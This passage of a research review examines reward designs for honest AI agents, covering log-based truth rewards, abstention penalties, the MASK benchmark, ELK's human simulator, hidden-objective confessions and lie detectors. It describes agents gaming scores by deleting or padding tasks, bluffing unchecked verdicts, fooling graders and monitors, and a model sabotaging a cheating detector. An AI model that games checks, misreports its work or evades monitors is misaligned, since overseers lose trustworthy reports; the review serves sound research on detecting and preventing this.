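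The true miss rate may be lower, since some of the responses labelled deceptive are barely deceptive. In one, the model discloses a security failure in almost the same words as the truthful version. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The responses also came from models that hadn't trained against the detector, so the test reveals a blind spot but doesn't measure how readily a model would learn to exploit it in training.

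### A true report of incomplete work

An agent's report can be entirely true and still hide that the agent manipulated its score. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent's score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete, and it can remove orders from the list.

To illustrate the problem, Kezendirane scripted two episodes with six orders each. In the first, the agent works through all six, gets two quantities wrong, leaves out the evidence for a third order and marks everything complete. In the second, it handles three orders correctly and deletes the other three. Both agents handled only three orders correctly, yet both score 100%. The first agent's report overstates its accuracy, while the second's is literally true because every order still on its list is complete.

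If a designer rewarded accurate reports, the agent that manipulated its score would earn more reward than the one that made honest mistakes. Kezendirane wrote both episodes by hand and trained no agent to produce them, so they show that such a report is possible but not that training leads to it.

Kezendirane wrote two rules meant to separate tricks from honest failures using the log of the agents' actions. One flags the removal of unfinished orders, and the other flags orders marked complete without evidence. In 60 episodes with an 8-billion-parameter agent, the rules caught all 14 attempts at these tricks and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. Under the study's main test, the best language model result was 9 of the 14, also with one false alarm.

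The rules don't cover a third trick, in which the agent raises the percentage by adding irrelevant orders that it can complete. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the stronger of the monitors tested, read 30 scripted examples and flagged none. It usually described the extra orders correctly but didn't treat them as manipulation. A smaller model flagged all 25 examples in the larger set, but its explanations didn't match what had happened. If a designer penalised only the first two tricks, an agent that still gained from a high score would have a reason to switch to the third.

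### Checks that use the record

A program that looks up facts in a game log is harder to fool than a learned lie detector. The detector relies on patterns in the text or in the model's activations, and a model can change those while still telling the listener the same thing. A log lookup gives the same result for a claim regardless of the agent's wording or internal state, so the agent can pass only by making a claim that the log supports.

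Wen and colleagues' study supports this reply. They also trained models on whether their answers were correct, checking answers to questions against the known answers and programs against the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem. These models gave more correct answers than the models trained on approval, and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

The contrast with the two-test reward suggests that coverage matters as well as objectivity. Both rewards came from running the program, so the model couldn't earn them by persuading a judge. But the model could pass two tests with a wrong program, and it learned to do so. A log of every movement covers claims about movements as thoroughly as the full set of tests covers a program. However, checking claims against the log doesn't test whether the agent mentioned the movement that mattered, and a language model can still make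 errors when it extracts claims from the agent's messages.

The environment records what each agent saw, which can help with some omissions. A designer could list events that a witness must report, such as a murder, and penalise a crewmate who leaves one out. If the verifier detects an omission with probability r and the penalty is c, the omission in the first table has an expected gain of 0.6 − rc. With a penalty of 3, the gain is negative once r is above 0.2. This works if the designer can predict which facts will matter. It may also lead agents to bury the required fact in a long list of others, as with the padded logs that Lang and colleagues predicted.

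Scoring the listener's beliefs, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, catches some misleading truths that would be missing from any list made in advance. If the imposter's true remark about Green turns the crew against Green, the crew's beliefs move away from the truth and the imposter loses reward. But an omission that leaves the listener's beliefs unchanged isn't penalized, as with the seller who mentions only the garage. A designer can also keep retraining the verifier, as e-PoG does with its monitor, so that p doesn't stay low for long.

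Most of the evidence for the incentive argument comes from these related kinds of training rather than from rewards based on a world state. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates are the clearest case with such a reward, because they invented evidence that it didn't check. Mirakhor's filter compared messages with a game log but involved no training.

QUACK would allow a more direct test. Experimenters could train imposters to win while varying the penalty for claims that contradict the log, then count false claims, vague claims and unmentioned rooms. They would also have to measure how far the crew's beliefs were from the truth after each meeting. If the argument is right, larger penalties would reduce false claims much more than they reduced errors in the crew's beliefs. If both fell by similar amounts, omission and vagueness would be less effective substitutes for lying than assumed.

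## Why rewarding true statements is not the same as training honesty

A reward based on a log depends on whether an agent's statements match what happened, while a reward for honesty would depend on whether they match what the agent believes. The two rewards are the same when the agent's beliefs are correct. They differ when the agent is mistaken or answers a question without knowing the answer.

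### Judging the statement or the speaker

Evans and colleagues would rather judge whether a system's statements are true than whether the system is honest. Checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and for many AI systems it isn't clear what "believe" means. A developer who wanted a system to lie without getting caught could also make the system hard to interpret. Training could produce such a system by accident if lying earned more reward.

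It can also be unclear whose beliefs matter. Evans and colleagues imagine a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. She hasn't lied, although the company arguably has. A main agent that passes on a subagent's false report is in a similar position. A truth check gives the same result for the report regardless of which part of the system had the correct information.

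They also worry about what they call strategic delusion, in which a system that gains by stating a falsehood, but may not contradict its own beliefs, could come to believe the falsehood. A seller trained this way might come to believe that every house is on a quiet street. It would pass a perfect honesty check and still mislead its buyers, but comparing its statements with the facts would reveal the error.

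Evans and colleagues point out that an honest system may be wrong about a great deal, but a fully truthful one is almost guaranteed to be honest. The second point applies only to systems that are nearly always right. Training often produces a system that is right some of the time, and some of its correct statements may be guesses.

The main objection to truth rewards is that they penalise honest mistakes and reward lucky guesses. If players spread out evenly and a crewmate invents a location for Green, the claim is true a quarter of the time on a four-room map and a tenth of the time on QUACK's ten-room map. A scheme that rewards true claims and ignores false ones therefore gives every such invention a positive expected reward.

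Evans and colleagues' negligence standard answers part of the objection, because it excuses mistakes that the system couldn't have recognised. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still fail if the system expressed too much confidence in it. But the standard deliberately ignores why the system made the statement, so a system that asserts a well-supported claim it disbelieves would pass.

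### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k, and saying "I don't know" earns r. An agent that is right with probability p earns p − k(1 − p) on average by answering. This is more than r when

p > (r + k) / (1 + k)

If r and k are both 0, the threshold is 0, so the agent should always guess. If r is 0 and k is 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

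Take a crewmate who thinks there is a 40% chance that Red is the imposter, 35% that it's Green and 25% that it's Blue:

| Reward for "I don't know" (r) | Penalty for a wrong accusation (k) | Confidence needed | What the crewmate should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | accuse Red |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30% | accuse Red |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | say it doesn't know |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | say it doesn't know |
| 0.3 | 1 | 65% | say it doesn't know |
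| 0 | 3 | 75% | say it doesn't know |

If a wrong accusation carries no penalty and abstaining earns no reward, the crewmate accuses Red even though it will be wrong 60% of the time. With a penalty of k = 1, the average accusation in QUACK would lose points, because fewer than half of the accusations named the imposter.

The threshold discourages guessing, but it also makes the agent withhold useful information. A crewmate that leans towards Red but answers "I don't know" doesn't tell the others what it suspects. The formula also assumes that the agent knows how likely it is to be right on each question, which trained models may not.

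### Paying for "I don't know"

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tried a reward of this kind on grade-school maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. If it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it would maximize its expected reward by answering everything when k is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34, and nothing when k is higher.

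| Penalty k | Confidence needed | Held-out problems on which the model abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With the penalty k at 2.93, the model initially stood to lose reward by answering, but its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 training steps, so it kept answering. With k at 9.4, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering. It then said "I don't know" even to problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The penalty was meant to discourage bluffing, but it taught the model to claim ignorance falsely. A crewmate trained with a penalty this harsh might say nothing about a murder it had witnessed.

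The model was only slightly selective about when to abstain. With k at 2.93, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the others. With lower penalties, it still answered most problems on which its success rate was below the threshold. Whether it abstained seems to have depended more on its average success rate over all problems than on its chances on each one.

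Other researchers have found similar behaviour. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a model temporarily abstained too often under one penalty and abstained on everything under a harsher one. They also cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning made models less willing to refuse unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding refusal only on them restored that willingness.

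### Paying for accurate confidence

An agent doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining if it can say how confident it is. Damani and colleagues (2026) add a score for stated confidence to the reward for a correct answer. In its simplest form, such a reward is

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the agent states. If the agent's real chance of being right is p, stating any other q costs it (q − p)² on average.

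The crewmate who is 40% sure that Red is the impostor earns 0.16 on average by saying so and −0.2 by claiming to be certain. Under Sarkar and colleagues' speaking reward, the same crewmate did best by presenting its suspicion as proof.

This reward can be computed from the facts alone, yet the agent earns the most on average by reporting its real degree of belief. So checking statements against the facts can train one kind of honesty without access to the agent's beliefs. But this works only if the agent has nothing else to gain from the number it states. If the crewmate says 90% when it believes 40%, it loses 0.25 on average. The rewards for winning and losing Among Us differ by 2, so exaggerating increases the crewmate's expected total reward if it raises the crew's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points.

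### When an unchecked claim pays better than trying

Some claims are easier to check than their opposites. If an agent says a program is buggy and gives an input on which it fails, anyone can run the program and confirm this. If the agent says the program is correct, tests can't prove that claim. Training that rewards the agent for saying "correct" whenever the tests pass will also reward it when the tests miss a bug. Agents that review software can likewise choose between saying "I found no problems" and doing the harder work of demonstrating one.

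Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff when the model says "correct" about a buggy program. Most of their paper predicts when reinforcement learning will teach a model to bluff. Let b be the pay for the unchecked verdict, v the pay for evidence that the checker accepts, and p the rate at which it accepts the model's evidence. On a buggy program, a bluff earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns pv on average. In the simplest version of their theory, honesty survives if

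pv / b > 1

They trained with GRPO, so whenever a group of responses contains both bluffs and attempts, the formula says which of them training will favour.

There is a complication. "Correct" is the right verdict on correct programs, so training rewards it there, and this also makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones. Taking this into account, Bottman and Oblomkov derive that a training step makes the model more honest when

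p̃v / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o c) / (W_t b)

Let h be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. The product h(1 − h) is largest when the model is undecided and zero when it always gives the same verdict. W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, and W_o is the sum over the correct ones. The average success rate, p̃, is weighted toward buggy programs on which the model is undecided. The loss from wrongly calling a correct program buggy is c. The factor s measures how strongly training on correct programs changes the verdict on buggy ones, compared with training on other buggy programs.

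Both sides of the inequality change during training. The model gets better at finding evidence, which raises p̃. It also settles its verdict on the correct programs, so W_o shrinks and κ falls. The race in the title is between attempts improving and bluffs replacing them.

### How the predictions held up

The experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In the code task, half the Python functions had a single planted bug. In the logic task, the model had to say whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. An unproved "yes" earned a reward of b, and "no" earned v only with a valid list of everything that did follow. In the third task, the model was given maths problems and could answer "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward.

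A run "survived" if the model still gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of the cases where bluffing was possible, and "collapsed" if it did so in at most 20%. The table shows where each happened. Two of the logic models had extra training that rewarded only valid evidence.

| Task and starting model | p before training | Every run collapsed at pv/b = | Every run survived at pv/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
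| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pv/b above 1 ended in collapse, which supports the simple rule as a safety margin. This result is weaker evidence that honesty breaks down exactly at 1, because most entries are based on one or two runs, and for code the turning point could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

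The best evidence for the race comes from a control that Bottman and Oblomkov call the lottery. It gave a reward of v with probability p, whether or not the evidence was valid. The average reward started out the same as with the real checker, but the model couldn't increase it by improving. In the two-level logic task at pv/b = 0.95, all four runs with the real checker lost much of their honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which was enough to bring pv/b above 1.

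The researchers also recorded a prediction before running the three-level task at pv/b = 0.92. They gave each run with the checker a 4% to 13% chance of surviving, and none of the three did. This is a weak test of the prediction, since those odds imply a 66% to 88% chance that none would survive. Their prediction that the checked runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs was more informative. The checked runs ended at 20% to 47%, and the lottery runs at 0.2% or less.

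The second formula predicts an early dip when the ratio is only slightly above 1. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen coding model called buggy fell from 66% to almost zero, then rose to 39% by the end of training. When the researchers trained it only on buggy programs, the dip disappeared, but the model soon called every correct program buggy too.

Too large a reward for the honest verdict caused the same problem. The researchers calculated that this would happen above a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models. At a ratio of 2, the models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct at the end of training. At a ratio of 3, they did so for only 45% and 52%. A crewmate rewarded too generously for successful accusations might likewise start accusing innocent players.

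These results are useful for setting rewards, but they measure honesty by whether a model gives the right verdict when bluffing is rewarded, which compares its answer with the world. To show that the collapsed models were bluffing rather than mistaken, Bottman and Oblomkov looked at the models' activations. Before training, they had fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell whether a statement followed. In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time.

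So the models had kept the distinction. But with its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the false cases as true, in agreement with the models' answers. The models may have known the truth and said otherwise, or their beliefs may have changed along with their answers, and the probe doesn't show which.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure honesty by finding out what a model says when it has no reason to lie. They wrote over 1,500 prompts that push a model towards a false statement, for example in a press release. They also ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A judge model works out what each response claims, and a program compares the claims:

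- if the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, the model has lied;
- if the belief contradicts the facts, the model is inaccurate.

A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is therefore inaccurate but honest. The models tested date from early 2025 or before:

| Model | Prompts on which it lied |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
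| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

Separating accuracy from honesty matters because, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used for training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). In a post presenting *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers conclude only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, because other ways of scoring honesty weaken the second correlation. A designer who tracked only accuracy could mistake a more knowledgeable model for a more honest one.

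MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model can also raise it by dodging the question. No model was openly honest on more than 46% of the prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore evaded the question or had no consistent belief on at least 27% of them. When a reader raised this objection to the score, the researchers replied that a version excluding cases without a belief, but keeping evasions, would be equally valid.

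Two checks suggest the labels are fairly good. Labels based on human readings of the responses agreed with the automated ones on 86.4% of 150 examples. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement was true, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

But MASK would be hard to turn into a training reward. If training rewarded a model whenever its statement under pressure matched its neutral answer, the model could earn the reward by telling the truth both times or by repeating the same falsehood. It could also answer the neutral questions inconsistently, so that it no longer had a belief to contradict. MASK avoids these problems as a test because the models haven't trained on it.

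### Why beliefs are hard to establish

A contradiction between two answers may not be a lie, even when the model hasn't been trained against the test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give three reasons to doubt that it is in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

A behaviour may deceive without any thought about the listener. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model trained to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from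 the monitor or simply have acquired a habit.

Second, a model prompted to play a deceptive character may treat the exchange as fiction and not intend anyone to believe what it says. Smith and colleagues raise this concern about MASK, using one of the prompts that privately give the model facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that MASK doesn't elicit the model's belief for prompts of this type, because the facts are already in the prompt. The same concern applies to imposters in Among Us, since the rules assign them the role of deceiver.

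The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes, so the model may sincerely give different answers to the neutral question and the pressured one. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding prompts that present new evidence. In a game, though, beliefs are supposed to change as players talk, so a crewmate that contradicts itself after hearing testimony may just have been persuaded.

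Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation to see what drives the behaviour, much as Hofstätter and colleagues did with the fruit questions. They consider this useful but often laborious, and training would require a verdict on every message.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to build models whose beliefs they could confirm. They trained 13 models to hold a secret, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it. The models stated the belief in their written reasoning, and the researchers discarded examples in which they didn't. To check that the models did more than state the belief, the researchers gave them new tasks that depended on it indirectly. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model had to choose a masculine or feminine verb form. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender that matched their trained belief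 in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%. An earlier model, which other researchers had trained to believe its user was female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

The researchers then tested four lie detectors on these models and on untrained models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

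| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a judge that read the model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had picked examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which gave the judge an advantage. They see this circularity as hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to detect the lie.

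These figures suggest that an honesty reward based on such detectors would be weak. If a detector has balanced accuracy A, the probability of being flagged is 2A − 1 higher for a lie than for an honest answer. For the probe that scored 0.65, the difference is 0.30, so the penalty for being flagged must be more than 3.3 times the gain from lying for honesty to earn the higher expected reward. At 0.52 it must be more than 25 times the gain, and at 0.50 no penalty is large enough. Training would probably lower the detectors' accuracy, because none of these models had yet learned to evade them.

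### What each reward can correct

A truth reward can correct falsehoods that the log contradicts, whatever caused them. It encourages an agent to remember better as well as to avoid lying.

An honesty reward would not penalize honest mistakes, so it would give a crewmate with a poor memory no reason to improve. But it could penalize a crewmate who makes up a claim that happens to be true, since the crewmate knows that it saw nothing. Neither an honesty reward nor a reward for true statements stops an imposter from misleading the others with true remarks.

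In Among Us, a designer could try training both accuracy and honesty. The listening loss already trains each crewmate's private survey answers towards the truth. A second reward could penalise the gap between what a crewmate says about a suspect and what it answered in the survey. A crewmate that adopted a false suspicion to match its speech would then incur a higher listening loss, which weakens the incentive for strategic delusion.

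The designer would have to add survey questions about who was where and what the crewmate saw. The crewmate's answers would still be statements, and could differ from whatever guides its speech. But the designer can check them against the log too, and a crewmate has less to gain by making them up because no other player hears them.

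## Whether training on checkable statements carries over to uncheckable ones

A designer can reward grounded statements only where there is a record to check them against. A game log shows where a crewmate went, and a transcript shows which files an agent opened. But agents also tell people things that no log covers, such as that a plan is safe, or that they have no goal besides the one the user gave them. The designer wants training on checkable claims to make the agent honest about these too. Whether it does depends on which rule the agent learns, because more than one rule can earn full reward on the checked claims.

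### Two rules that fit the same training

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best to them. Those actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

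To predict such footage, the predictor must have worked out in some form that the tampering happens. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an additional part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply reliable answers only for cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases:

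- the direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms;
- the human simulator says what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as a person can tell what happened. When the tampering would fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond was stolen, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

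The same split can arise with a groundedness reward. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point whenever its statement about a program agrees with the results of some tests. The table compares an agent that reports what it knows with one that reports what the tests will show.

| Situation | Tests | Agent that reports what it knows | Agent that reports what the tests will show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the program works | pass | "It works" (1 point) | "It works" (1 point) |
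| Training: the program has a bug | fail | "It has a bug" (1 point) | "It has a bug" (1 point) |
| Training: the program works, but a test is faulty | fail | "It works" (0 points) | "It has a bug" (1 point) |
| In use: the program has a bug that no test covers | pass | "It has a bug" | "It works" |

If the tests are always right during training, an agent that reports what it knows and an agent that predicts the test result both earn full reward, so the reward doesn't favour either. If 1% of the training programs have a faulty test, the first agent averages 0.99 points and the second averages 1. Faulty tests therefore favour predicting the test result over reporting what the agent knows. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about people mislabelling footage.

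### Reasons to expect either rule

Christiano and colleagues think a reporter might well learn to translate, since the predictor has already done the work of figuring out what is going on. They also considered ways to make this more likely by adding a penalty during training, and for each penalty they looked for a case in which it would fail:

| What training penalises | Why this could favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
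|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only the facts in question | The predictor's concepts may be so unlike ours that translating them is more complex than imitating a person |
| Computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while the simulator has to reason from the footage again | If the training cases are easy to reason about, imitating a person is cheap |
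| Relying on the final footage | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera shows | It may be clear that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is clear whether it is |
| Inconsistent answers to similar cases | A simulator admits tampering only where a person could spot it, and this pattern may give it away | The reporter may learn to look consistent |

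Penalising a reporter for relying on the final footage can fail. For example, a robber might rig the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody could ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even though the robber may not have decided whether to take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can then say "safe" immediately, without relying on the final footage.

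These cases don't show that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works regardless of how the predictor reasons, so they rejected a method once they found one coherent case against it, however unlikely. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. Their report also describes two more relaxed views. One is that simple training on easy questions will generalise well enough in practice. The other is that developers can stick to weaker systems whose work people can check piece by piece, and use those systems to help find a better solution.

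### What a game log adds

A game's log comes from the environment, which avoids one difficulty with the SmartVault, whose training answers come from people, who can be fooled. Christiano and colleagues say that such a source of truth would help if it covered cases that human observers would get wrong. A game designer can create as many of these cases as needed. For example, everyone else at the meeting might have good reason to suspect Green when one crewmate saw Red commit the murder. A crewmate that accuses Green, as a human onlooker would, then loses reward.

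But this excludes only one of the wrong rules the crewmate could learn. It could still learn to say what the verifier will accept, which in a game with a perfect log is the same as the truth. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar problem when a person operates the vault, tries to trick other people, and then labels the footage using inside knowledge. A reporter could match those labels by imitating an ideal observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would miss only tricks beyond human understanding, which never appear in training with human operators.

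The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for better ideas, included a proposal to use pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. This would remove pure human simulators, but a reporter's answers can differ without both being right. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that also aims to separate cases where a model predicts that the diamond will stay in place from cases where it predicts tampering.

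### Training on factual errors, testing on secret goals

Researchers can test how far honesty carries over by training a model on one kind of statement and testing it on another that wasn't checked in training. They need to know the right answers to score the test, so these experiments don't cover statements that nobody can check.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each used twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. In both versions, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The model therefore learned to answer such questions wrongly about half the time and to admit its mistakes when asked.

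The researchers then gave the model much longer tasks, with 20 to 150 turns of conversation or tool use. The system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, contained an objective and an order to keep it secret. For example, as a travel agent, the model had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and as a tutor, it had to get its user to reveal an email address.

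After each job, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model admits most hidden objectives and rarely claims one it doesn't have. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one and scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98. When asked follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original revealed none. The trained model still completed its hidden objectives about as often as the original, so the training didn't improve its behavior during the job.

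The training and the test differ greatly in subject and length, but they are closer than they seem because the model could read the hidden objective in its prompt. The trained model still detected most hidden objectives when it answered questions about jobs that the original GPT-4.1 had done, though it revealed fewer details. A goal that a model picked up in training would be harder to report, because the model may not be able to put it into words.

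Some of the effect may also come from the model giving less weight to its system prompt. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. A model that gives its system prompt less weight will also be more likely to reveal secrets in it. Li, Phuong and Tan think this contributed but doubt that it was the main cause.

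### Training has to follow the model's beliefs

*Spilling the Beans* reports two further experiments that are directly relevant to groundedness rewards. In one, the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves and trained the model only to admit them. Most of the benefit disappeared. The model revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any of the four tasks, and detection fell sharply on two of them. The researchers suggest that the model has to learn to make the errors itself because this makes it less truthful at first, which gives the training on admissions something to correct. In the other experiment, training the model only to give wrong answers cut its accuracy at judging those answers from 99% to 72% (guessing would score 50%).

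If the same holds in games, rewarding a crewmate for reporting its route accurately would not make it more honest elsewhere if it already reports accurately. The designer would need to train it in situations where it would otherwise have lied.

For the other experiment, the researchers picked very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, and so presumably believed it. They trained one version of the model to call its statements true or false according to the facts, and another according to its own beliefs. The version trained on the facts mostly stopped admitting its hidden objectives. The version trained on its beliefs regained much, but not all, of the honesty seen in the original experiment, even though it had learned to call true statements false and false ones true.

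So the training that carried over taught the model to say what it believes. A reward based on a log does the opposite when an imposter has misled a crewmate, because the crewmate has to say something it doesn't believe to earn the reward. Enough of these cases could teach it to guess what the verifier will reward, much as faulty tests do in the table above. The effect might be weaker in a game, because the experiment used examples to imitate rather than a reward, and a crewmate would seldom try saying something it disbelieves. A designer could reduce the effect further by leaving out claims that the crewmate had no way of getting right.

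### Honesty training tested on five kinds of lie

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried general honesty training at Anthropic. They wrote about 10,000 system prompts that told a model to deceive, such as one in which a car expert has to play down serious brake problems. They then trained models to reveal such instructions when asked, or to admit that an earlier answer had been misleading. The training used no examples from the five settings in which they tested the result:

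- MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues;
- multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers wrongly when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose;
- maths problems that a specially trained model answers badly unless the prompt contains a password;
- questions about coded instructions that a model has learned to follow and to deny following;
- questions about a goal that a model acquired in training and learned to hide.

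The average honesty rate across the five models rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when a prompt also asked for honesty. Training on unrelated material, such as code or web pages, had a clearly smaller effect. This comparison matters because three of the models had learned to lie through extra training, and almost any further training might have disrupted that behavior.

With the best combination of training and prompting, honesty reached about 80% or more on MASK, the harmful questions and the coded instructions. MASK is the setting most like the training examples. The model with the hidden goal improved least, and honesty training alone brought its honesty to 36%. Wang and colleagues can't say how high that figure could go, because nobody knows how well the model understands its own goal.

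There are two reasons to be cautious about the overall gain. First, the researchers kept only harmful questions on which the model lied, so the honesty rate on them started at 0% and any change had to be an improvement. Second, the models trained to lie may not know that their statements are false. Cooney and colleagues found that many such models don't demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say. Wang and colleagues checked for this, but concede that the model with the password may be confused rather than lying.

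### A separate report that earns reward only for honesty

An agent that cheated on a task has a reason to deny it if confessing would lose it the reward for the task. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed this reason by scoring the confession separately from the task. After the model answered, they prompted it to report which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and anything uncertain. A judge model scored this report only for accuracy, and the score did not affect the reward for the answer.

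Suppose the agent earns 1 point by tricking a grader and 0.5 for an accurate confession. If it lost the point by confessing, it would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, so it would do better to deny the trick. If the two rewards are separate, it gets 1.5 for confessing and 1 for denying. It keeps the point it earned by cheating either way, so confession training by itself doesn't discourage cheating. If the developer later penalised the answers the agent had confessed to, the agent would again have a reason to deny.

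The researchers mixed this training into OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning, then tested confessions in unfamiliar situations where models sometimes cheat or make things up. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before this training, which improved its confessions somewhat. It isn't clear that the model became more honest, because the team found no case, before or after training, of it deliberately leaving out a misdeed. The remaining mistakes came from confusion or ambiguity, so the training may mainly have made the reports more thorough.

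In another experiment, the model learned to fool a weak grader meant to count the words in each line. As it got better at fooling the grader, it also confessed more reliably, until it admitted nearly every miscount. This result is more encouraging because the reward for the answer favoured deceiving the grader. But the experiment did not include a model that learned the same trick without confession training, which might have confessed just as readily when asked.

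The judge could check only what it could recognise in the answer and the surrounding record, so a model could earn full reward by confessing only what the judge would have found anyway. This is the human simulator's rule applied to the model's own conduct. An experimenter could test for this by giving the model chances to cheat in ways that the experimenter can see but the judge can't.

Wang and colleagues had less success with a separate channel. They trained an "honest-only" mode, marked by tags in the text, hoping it would have all the model's knowledge without its tendency to lie. The model still sometimes lied in this mode, and its ordinary replies also became more honest, so the two modes evidently didn't stay separate. Training the model to be honest in general worked at least as well. The results may look so different from OpenAI's because Wang's models were under strong pressure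 to lie, while OpenAI's were under little.

### From chat to agents

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that standard safety training removed misalignment on chat-like tests but not on agentic ones. In one case, a model that had to build a detector for cheating wrote instructions that looked credible but were designed to miss subtle cheats. Li and colleagues, who developed e-PoG, cite this work as evidence that the effect of safety training depends on context and that such training may even lead to subtler deception.

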